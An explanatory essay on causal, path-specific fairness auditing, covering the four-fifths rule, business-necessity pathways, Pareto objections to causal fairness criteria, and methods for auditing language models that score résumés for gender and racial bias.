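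The grounds for justifying a pathway conflict most sharply when injustice makes a prediction accurate. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, imagines a business owner who wants a loan and whose customers are prejudiced. The customers' prejudice makes default a real risk, so a bank could defend a refusal as a business necessity, even though refusing adds to the injustice. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the loss if such a business fails, so that the bank doesn't bear all of it, but this doesn't settle whether the pathway is justified.

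### An objection about hidden causes

The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis on different grounds. Comparing men and women within departments can mislead if something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Family connections produced false findings in the same way in the earlier hiring example.

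Bhadane and colleagues worked out what can be inferred from the data if such hidden causes exist. For each department, they calculate the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, calculate the same share for women, and keep the larger. They do the same for applicants who were rejected there, then add the two numbers. If the sum exceeds 1 for any department, sex must have affected admission directly. Otherwise the data are compatible both with a direct effect and with none. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the Berkeley figures, and the sum never exceeded 1, so they call the question of fairness undecidable from these data.

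The test had little chance of finding anything. Applicants were spread over six departments, so the largest sum is only 0.32, for department C. Under Bhadane and colleagues' bounds, being a woman could change the chance of admission to department C by anywhere from −81 to +74 percentage points, though the extremes require implausibly strong hidden causes. The data therefore don't prove that Berkeley was fair, but Bickel's conclusion remains reasonable for someone who thinks such causes were weak.

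### Does 0.80 mean anything for part of a gap?

If the address pathway is unjustified, the employer that dislikes certain neighborhoods has an unjustified ratio of 0.81 and a total ratio of 0.68. The four-fifths rule applies to the whole gap in selection rates, so the employer fails it. The rule has no version for the unjustified part, so a ratio of 0.81 there does not count as a pass.

The closest official precedent concerns the components of a hiring process. Under federal guidance, which is still in force for now, employers should evaluate the individual components when the whole process has adverse impact. The Supreme Court went further in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written promotion exam, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates, and argued that these promotion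 rates excused the exam. The Court disagreed because the exam had excluded individual Black candidates.

A component's ratio compares how many people in each group pass a real step. A path ratio compares hiring rates, at least one of which is usually counterfactual, so the precedent doesn't transfer directly. There are also practical reasons not to apply 0.80 to path ratios:

- An auditor can make any gap pass by splitting it. A ratio of 0.68 is the product of four factors of 0.91.
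- The threshold is far too lenient for the direct path. A factor of 0.90 would pass, yet Title VII doesn't permit an employer to hire people of one race at 90% of the rate of equally suitable people of another.
- A difference of 0.01 decides the matter in the example, and few audits can estimate a path ratio that precisely.

Researchers have chosen their own limits on how much discrimination to tolerate, such as Zhang and colleagues' 5 percentage points and Nabi and Shpitser's odds ratios of 0.95 to 1.05. These limits have no legal authority. For the part of the disparity that runs through unjustified pathways, an auditor should report the ratio, its interval and the number of jobs lost, and compare the ratio with 1.

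### Business-necessity sets

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) formally represent the justified paths as a string of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each path that business necessity permits. For the direct, qualification and address paths, in that order, there are eight possible strings, and (0, 1, 0) permits only qualification.

The extremes correspond to two well-known criteria for predictions. Statistical parity, at (0, 0, 0), requires predictions to be unrelated to group. Predictive parity, at (1, 1, 1), requires people with the same predicted score to have the same actual outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to. A predictor can't satisfy both unless the groups' actual outcomes are the same. Plečko and Bareinboim see the criteria as the ends of a range, with the choice of permitted paths determining the position between them, though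 critics of algorithmic fairness often cite the conflict as a dilemma.

They also limit permitted paths, which most earlier work had left unconstrained. The effect of group on the prediction along a permitted path should equal its effect on the real outcome along that path. Suppose 70% of qualified and 40% of unqualified employees do well in a job. If group 1's qualified share is 20 percentage points lower, qualification accounts for a gap of 0.2 × 0.30 = 6 points in actual performance. A model that predicts success for 90% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified produces a gap of 0.2 × 0.70 = 14 points along the same path, more than double the actual one. Because the path is legitimate, an auditor who only asked whether qualifications are job-related would miss this increase.

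The limit is only as reliable as the record of outcomes. If managers rate members of group 1 unfairly, a model that reproduces their ratings exactly will meet it. Chiappa and Isaac make a similar criticism of the debate over COMPAS. The developer of COMPAS argued that people with the same score reoffend at similar rates whatever their race. But police concentrate patrols in a few neighborhoods, often ones with many non-white and low-income residents, and this affects who is recorded as reoffending. A perfect prediction of that record would satisfy predictive parity and still reflect the effects of the patrols.

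Plečko and Bareinboim later proposed comparing how much removing each path reduces the gap between groups with how much it increases prediction error. They average both over every order in which the paths could be removed. In US census data on salaries from 2018, removing the direct effect of sex reduced the gap most for each unit of lost accuracy, while removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most. An employer could use such figures to argue for or against a practice, but accuracy here means agreement with existing salaries. If those salaries are discriminatory, some of the measured loss in accuracy results only from removing that discrimination.

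### Observers with different causal models

People who agree on which paths are unfair can still disagree about which paths exist. The two simulated loan officers in Álvarez's study differ only on whether there is an arrow from gender to credit risk. At the same cut-off, the officer whose graph includes the arrow approves about 24% of women and 83% of men, while the other approves 44% and 61%, so the ratios of women's approval rate to men's are 0.29 and 0.72. Even the direction of the total effect differs between the two models. If all the applicants were women instead of men, approvals would fall by 45 percentage points under one model and rise by about 10 under the other.

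Accuracy doesn't help to choose between the two models. The chance of ranking a randomly chosen good borrower above a bad one is 0.563 for one model and 0.555 for the other, and guessing would give 0.5. Álvarez treats the models as competing worldviews and says that preferring one as the reference is a normative judgment. Whether a direct effect of gender would be fair is a normative question, but whether the effect exists is a factual one, and the data here were too limited to answer it. The estimated coefficient for the arrow was 0.383, and two standard errors below that is 0.003, which is practically no arrow. A larger sample might have brought the officers closer to agreement, although they could still disagree because of hidden confounding.

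An institution that can choose its causal graph after a complaint will be tempted to choose one that makes its decisions look fair. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose that institutions publish a graph before using a model, with every path marked as allowed or disallowed. Each decision would carry a digital fingerprint of that graph, so that nobody could relabel a path later without being detected. The audit would report the share of people whose decision would change if the attribute changed only along disallowed paths.

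Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the measure on 10,000 simulated credit applicants:

| Simulated situation | Share of decisions that would change |
|---|---|
| Gender acts only through allowed variables | 0.0% |
| Direct penalty on gender | 43.0% |
| Direct penalty, but the graph omits the arrow | 1.2% |

In the first situation, the model approved women at 79% of men's rate, which would have failed the four-fifths rule. The last row shows the weakness of the scheme, because an institution can commit to a wrong graph, honestly or otherwise, and pass its own audit. (The study also simulated discrimination through age as a proxy, but gender has no effect on age in its equations, so that result is hard to interpret.)

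Two experts independently labeled the arrows. Their agreement was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are admissible, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Those figures are respectable, but they come from two people considering a handful of variables. Where disagreement remains, an auditor can report the unjustified ratio under each serious list of admissible arrows, as in the table for the employer that uses addresses.

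### Forcing decisions to satisfy a criterion

Researchers can measure the effect along an unfair path without requiring every decision rule to have no such effect. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that this requirement can backfire. They consider a college with limited places and a set of people who all want more graduates and, to differing degrees, more students from an underrepresented group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy, also within the college's limit on places, that all of these people prefer.

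Their main theorem covers several causal criteria, including counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these criteria is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is a technical term meaning, roughly, that exceptions are as rare as a randomly thrown dart landing exactly on a given line. The theorem assumes that the people judging the policy would rank applicants within each group in the same order and agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all. It also assumes that applicants' value to the college varies continuously.

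An efficient policy always admits the best applicants in each group down to some cut-off. A fairness criterion sets several constraints on how different groups' cut-offs relate, and one set of cut-offs can satisfy them all only by coincidence.

A second theorem is more striking. Suppose the unfair path runs from race through educational opportunities to test scores, and the criterion must hold among applicants with the same race and score. Then, under fairly mild conditions, the college has to admit everyone with the same probability:

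1. Take the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission.
2. The criterion requires this chance to equal the average chance of the same people's counterparts in the other group. Some of those counterparts have high scores and some have low ones.
3. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. Everyone in the other group must therefore have the highest chance too.
4. Everyone else's chance is also an average over counterparts who all have the highest chance, so it is the same.

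Such a lottery can produce fewer graduates and admit fewer students from group 1 than another policy would. For example, a college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each group. Sixty applicants in group 0 and 30 in group 1 have high scores, and 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would graduate. A lottery admits about 50 people from each group, and about 58 of the 100 students graduate. If the college instead admitted 45 high scorers from group 0, and all 30 high scorers and 25 low scorers from group 1, the number of graduates would rise to 70 and the number of students from group 1 to 55.

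The lottery result has important exceptions. If belonging to group 1 lowers everyone's score by the same amount, as in the interview example with a fixed 8-point penalty, the college can satisfy the criterion by lowering group 1's cut-off by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice. The result also doesn't apply to criteria that only restrict an average over the population, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, although the main theorem usually applies to them. If the only unfair path is the direct one, the criterion only requires the college to ignore race, so the college can still select by test score.

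### Replies to the Pareto objection

Some later researchers accept the result. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference (2023)* proposes a different measure of unfairness, based on how decisions affect people's lives, that is compatible with a range of efficient policies. Plečko and Bareinboim also find that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict, and try to show how much each path contributes.

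Silva, a co-author of *Counterfactual Fairness*, distinguishes predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness originally constrained predictions, and a college can combine a fair prediction of success with other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from a certain background. This distinction limits the reach of the theorem, which is about decisions, but it does not help a college that requires its final decisions to satisfy the criterion.

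The theorem also takes people's aims as given. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) argues that designers should examine the aim before adding constraints. If an employer's measure of a good hire is a rating from prejudiced managers, the most efficient policy will reproduce their prejudice. This reply is strong for hiring but weaker for the college example, where graduation and diversity are both reasonable aims.

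*Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) concludes more generally that, for any definition of social welfare and any of several common fairness constraints, there is some population for which a designer pursuing welfare and a designer imposing the constraint will choose different policies. Constraints might still be right, but they need a justification other than welfare. Employment law supplies one for the direct path, since it gives people a right not to lose a job because of race, even if everyone else would benefit. It also restricts the alternatives. Policies that produce more welfare than the constrained ones often use a different cut-off for each group, and since 1991 Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests on the basis of race or sex.

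The Pareto objection is weak against an audit, because an auditor who reports an unjustified ratio of 0.81 is describing the employer's decisions, not prescribing a rule for making them. The employer can then compare remedies by their consequences. If it stopped considering addresses, the total ratio would rise from 0.68 to 0.76, and if it also treated the groups alike, to 0.84. The remaining gap comes from qualifications. Suppose the auditor classed that path as unjustified too, because group 1 had worse schools. The employer could remove the effect by ignoring qualifications, which would give it less capable staff, or it could pay for training, from which both the employer and the applicants would gain more.

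## Auditing language models that screen résumés

In March 2026, Yu and colleagues ran both kinds of audit on seven language models that score résumés. They first had to build a dataset, because real résumés rarely record an applicant's race and most earlier test sets change only the name on a fixed résumé. This removes the link between group and qualifications, so auditors can't use those test sets to measure how much of a gap passes through qualifications.

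### Résumés built from population data

The dataset, PopResume, contains 60,884 synthetic résumés: 17,632 for nurses, 16,188 for schoolteachers, 13,370 for software developers, 7,784 for accountants and 5,910 for construction laborers. Yu and colleagues built each one in four steps:

1. Draw a worker aged 18 to 44 from the 2023 American Community Survey, with that person's gender, race, age, state and education.
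2. Predict the worker's years of experience from a second survey, which follows households over time.
3. Draw a first name that fits the person's gender and age from Social Security records, and a surname that fits the person's race from census statistics.
4. Turn these facts into text by fixed rules, with fictional schools, employers and job duties.

The groups differ in education, experience and address roughly as the same groups do among American workers. The sample consists of people already working in each occupation, who may differ from applicants for jobs in it.

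Yu and colleagues divide the mediators into qualifications (education and experience), which an employer could defend as a business necessity, and proxies (name and state). Let S(t, q, r) be the average score if the model treats applicants as group t, while they have the qualifications of group q and the proxies of group r. With women as group 0 and men as group 1, the effects are

direct = S(1, 0, 0) − S(0, 0, 0)

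qualifications = ½ { [S(1, 1, 0) − S(1, 0, 0)] + [S(1, 1, 1) − S(1, 0, 1)] }

proxies = ½ { [S(1, 0, 1) − S(1, 0, 0)] + [S(1, 1, 1) − S(1, 1, 0)] }.

The last two formulas average over both orders of changing the mediators, and the three effects add up to the total. The direct change always comes first, so averaging removes only part of the dependence on order.

The split also requires a decision about paths that go through both kinds of mediator. A state's schools may affect its residents' education, and Yu and colleagues count the path from address through education to the score as a proxy effect. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) states that the effect along permitted paths is identifiable if, for every variable on the permitted list, the list also includes all of that variable's causes that the attribute affects. A list with education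 but not address fails this condition, because address would be a recanting witness. Counting the path as a proxy effect avoids the problem, but it classifies part of education's influence as redlining.

### Totals and pathways for the same models

Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the résumés as text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2 8B, GPT-4o and, again, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a photo of the applicant. Each model scored how well the applicant suited the job from 0 to 100.

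Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the results may not carry over. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the current generation, on 24,024 paired job postings each. The direction of racial bias reversed between generations, and only one of the 14 models favored names associated with white people.

Five occupations, three formats, two attributes (gender and race) and four models per format make 120 cases. Yu and colleagues sort them by which effects have a 95% interval that excludes zero:

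| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé doesn't state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel, leaving a total near zero | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications alone | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies alone | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The patterns overlap, and some cases fit none of them. "Alone" only means that the analysis detected no other effect. The groups of six are also weak evidence, because 120 intervals at the 95% level would produce about six false positives for any one effect even if every true effect were zero.

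Four examples show what the pathways add to the total. Positive numbers favor men or white applicants:

| Case | Total | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers, gender | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 |
| Llama 3.1, teachers, gender | +0.98 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.83 |
| Gemini (text), software developers, race | −0.77 | −0.06 | −0.75 | +0.05 |
| Gemini (text), accountants, gender | +1.08 | +5.25 | −6.21 | +2.03 |

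A total-effect audit would clear GPT-4o-mini in the first row, but the path-specific effects show that men gained 1.6 points from their education and experience and lost about as much in other ways. The totals in the second and third rows are similar in size, but the employer could probably defend only the gap for teachers, because it comes from qualifications, while the gap for software developers comes from names and addresses.

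### From score differences to ratios

These effects are differences in average score. To get ratios, an auditor can divide the same five averages instead of subtracting them:

direct = S(1, 0, 0) / S(0, 0, 0)

qualifications = √{ [S(1, 1, 0) / S(1, 0, 0)] × [S(1, 1, 1) / S(1, 0, 1)] }

proxies = √{ [S(1, 0, 1) / S(1, 0, 0)] × [S(1, 1, 1) / S(1, 1, 0)] }.

Taking the square root of a product instead of the ordinary average makes the three ratios multiply to the total ratio. If the women in the GPT-4o-mini case averaged 80 points, the ratios would be about 0.989, 1.021 and 0.990, with men in the numerator, and the total would be 1.000. The real averages are not public. Yu and colleagues released the résumés but not the models' scores, so an auditor who wants ratios has to rerun the models.

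Ratios of average scores are a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, and one group averages 80 while the other averages 81.6. The ratio of the averages is 0.98, but the ratio of selection rates depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Lower-scoring group selected | Higher-scoring group selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 84% | 91% | 0.93 |
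| 88 | 5.5% | 10.0% | 0.55 |

The same 1.6-point gap easily passes the four-fifths rule at one cut-off and badly fails it at the other. An auditor should therefore apply the employer's cut-off, then estimate the five averages with "selected or not" as the outcome.

### A direct effect that should be zero

The 49 direct effects are puzzling. In the 80 cases without photos, the models received only a résumé whose content depended on the applicant's age, education, experience, name and state. If a man and a woman have identical résumés, the model receives the same input for both and should give the same score, apart from random variation. S(1, 0, 0) should therefore equal S(0, 0, 0), and the direct effect should be zero.

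Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred gender or race from names or education and used the inference in scoring. Models may well do this, but gender or race would then affect the score through the name or education, which is an indirect effect by the study's definitions.

Another possible explanation is that the analysis used coarser information than the models did. To keep the estimates stable, Yu and colleagues classified first names as typical of men, typical of women or neutral, using a 75% threshold. They classified surnames as Asian, Black, white or neutral, and merged the states into four regions and seven levels of education into three.

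Grouping names can create a false direct effect. Suppose a model gives 82 points to résumés with strongly feminine names, 81 to those with mildly feminine names and 80 to those with masculine names, and the analysis puts all feminine names in one category. If 90% of the women in that category have strongly feminine names, they average 81.9. The few men in it mostly have mildly feminine names and average 81.1. The analysis would show a direct effect of −0.8 for men, although the scores depend only on names. The proxy effect would also be negative, since masculine names get the lowest scores. So if grouping explained an observed direct effect, that effect should usually have the same sign as the proxy effect.

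The published results mostly show the reverse. Both effects are significant in 33 of the 80 cases, and they have opposite signs in 22 of these. Grouping education levels could produce some of the opposite signs, because men and women in the same broad level may hold different degrees. But in 16 of the 22 cases the direct effect is larger than the qualifications effect or points the other way, so grouping is unlikely to be the main cause.

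A lack of comparable people fits the results better. Both S(1, 0, 0) and S(1, 1, 0) require scores for men with women's names, and very few men have such names. If the estimates for these men are 3 points too high, the direct effect rises by 3 points and the proxy effect falls by 3. The total doesn't change, and neither does the qualifications effect, because the error cancels in S(1, 1, 0) − S(1, 0, 0). This produces large direct and proxy effects with opposite signs, much like the +5.25 and −6.21 for accountants. Opposite signs are also more common for gender (15 of 21 cases) than for race (7 of 12), which fits this explanation because first names separate men from women more sharply than surnames separate white from non-white people.

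This evidence is indirect. Yu and colleagues propose testing their method on models with a deliberately planted bias, but leave that to future work. An easier check would be to replace the language model with a simple formula, such as a score based only on years of experience. Any direct effect the analysis then found would be an error.

Until someone runs such a check, it is safer to report the direct and proxy effects as one sum, because this error doesn't affect the total. For Gemini and accountants the sum is −0.96, so the two alarming figures add up to an advantage of about one point for women.

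Using the sum also changes which cases count as cancellation. In four of the six cases that Yu and colleagues identify, the qualifications effect is not significant, so the apparent cancellation is mostly between the direct and proxy effects and may not be real. But the full results contain ten cases in which the qualifications effect is significant and the total is not, and only two of these are among the six. Total-effect audits would therefore still have missed opposing effects, but often in different cases from those the study lists.

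Photos create a direct path, because the study generates each photo from the person's gender, race and age and doesn't count it as a mediator. When InternVL2 scored construction laborers, adding photos increased its total gap in favor of men from 0.07 to 7.16 points. The résumés were otherwise the same, so the photos account for the increase. An auditor can conclude this by comparing two total effects, without estimating how the model would treat men with women's names.

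### Editing the prompt

An auditor can put men's names on women's résumés and have the language model score them again. The average change in score is the effect of the names with qualifications held fixed, as in name-swap experiments on employers. Because the model can score both versions of the same résumé, the auditor sees both potential outcomes.

Like the experiments on employers, this kind of audit leaves out any gap that comes through qualifications, and its average result depends on the mix of résumés. PopResume's résumés would be a good choice because their mix of qualifications follows population data.

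A more basic difficulty is that language models react to almost any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence, a difference that chance could easily explain. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant, but much smaller than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

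For a fair comparison, the paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap does. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text altered by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. They therefore had another model rewrite each prompt until the amount of change matched that of the swap.

They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice, which had concluded that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures of change and two models. Only five showed a significantly larger change than a matched paraphrase produced. None of the five involved gender, and all involved the smaller model and an edit that added expressive language, such as exclamations.

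Asking the model the same question several times is not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed answers more than repetition did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them more than the paraphrase did on any measure.

These comparisons mostly measure how much the answers change, but an audit for discrimination must also measure the direction of the change. Suppose a name swap and a paraphrase each change 150 of a model's decisions on 1,000 résumés. The paraphrase turns 75 acceptances into rejections and 75 rejections into acceptances, so the acceptance rate stays the same. The name swap turns 110 acceptances into rejections and 40 rejections into acceptances, which lowers the acceptance rate by 7 percentage points and puts a group at a disadvantage.

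Yang and colleagues also offer a method that measures the direction of an effect, and they found a clear gender bias with it. They gave two models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5, an odds ratio of about 0.6. But the share of answers that changed was less than one percentage point higher for the gender swap than for a paraphrase. For most biographies, the models gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of this size rarely altered the answer. Counting only changed answers could therefore miss the bias, and reporting only the odds ratio would greatly exaggerate its practical effect on these biographies. The same shift could change many more decisions in a hiring system with many applicants close to the cut-off.

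Some of the negative findings are less conclusive for the same reason. Yang and colleagues re-examined a benchmark of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 comparisons by gender, race or age differed significantly from the effect of paraphrasing. The tests ignored the direction of changes, so they could miss a real and consistent shift in favor of Black people. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too demanding. Yang and colleagues therefore say that a null result means the effect can't be distinguished from that of rewording, not necessarily that there is no effect.

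Models that write about applicants need a different check from models that score them. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines résumé summaries and reports that the factual parts stay stable when the name changes, while bias concentrates in the evaluative parts, so an auditor who checked only the facts would miss it. If the auditor uses another model to grade the summaries, the grader may be biased too. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used grading model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. To address this, they rewrite both responses to refer to the same person and grade them under the same prompt.

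### Audits of single decisions

A rejected applicant wants to know about one decision, not an average. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a check with three steps:

1. Record the applicant's score and the decision.
2. Set sex, race and similar inputs to the values of the privileged group, leave education and other qualifications alone, and score the applicant again.
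3. Flag the decision if the second score falls on the other side of the cut-off.

Barach tested the method on statistical models trained on the Adult income data and the COMPAS data, not on language models or real hiring software. In the Adult test, a predicted income above $50,000 counted as advancing to the next round. Changing sex, race and an indicator for being over 40 altered 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. In 0.90% of decisions, the model rejected a person who would have advanced after the change.

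In the other 7.1% of decisions, which Barach doesn't discuss, people advanced but would have failed with the "privileged" values. That can't happen in such a model if every input moves to its most favorable value. The likely cause is the age indicator, because the study treats people over 40 as disadvantaged even though older workers often earn more.

The proposed remedy, reversing every flagged decision, raises the ratio of women's rate to men's from 0.078 to 0.449. Barach presents this as a large improvement that still falls short of 0.80 because education and working hours also differ by sex. But the published figures imply that most of the improvement in the ratio would come from turning men down, since men's rate would fall from about 18% to 8% while women's would rise only from about 1.4% to 3.6%.

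The study's definition of bias also almost guarantees the method's high reported accuracy. Barach measures how well the size of the score change identifies biased decisions, and gets 0.963 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Barach defines a biased decision as one that the same score change pushes across the cut-off. The check can establish that a particular model's use of sex or race changed a particular decision, but not whether the qualifications themselves reflect discrimination or whether the model uses a proxy that the auditor failed to list.

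With a language model, the second step requires editing text, so one changed decision is weak evidence. If paraphrasing a résumé changes the decision almost as often as swapping the name does, most of the flagged applicants might have got a different result from any small edit.

An auditor can deal with this by scoring the same résumé under many different names. Suppose a model accepts an applicant's résumé with 35 of 50 men's names and 20 of 50 women's names. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 3.0), and using many names averages out the peculiarities of each one. The two sets of names should also suggest similar ages and social classes. For 1,000 rejected applicants this would take 100,000 scores, which is practical for an auditor with access to the model, but a rejected applicant usually has no such access.
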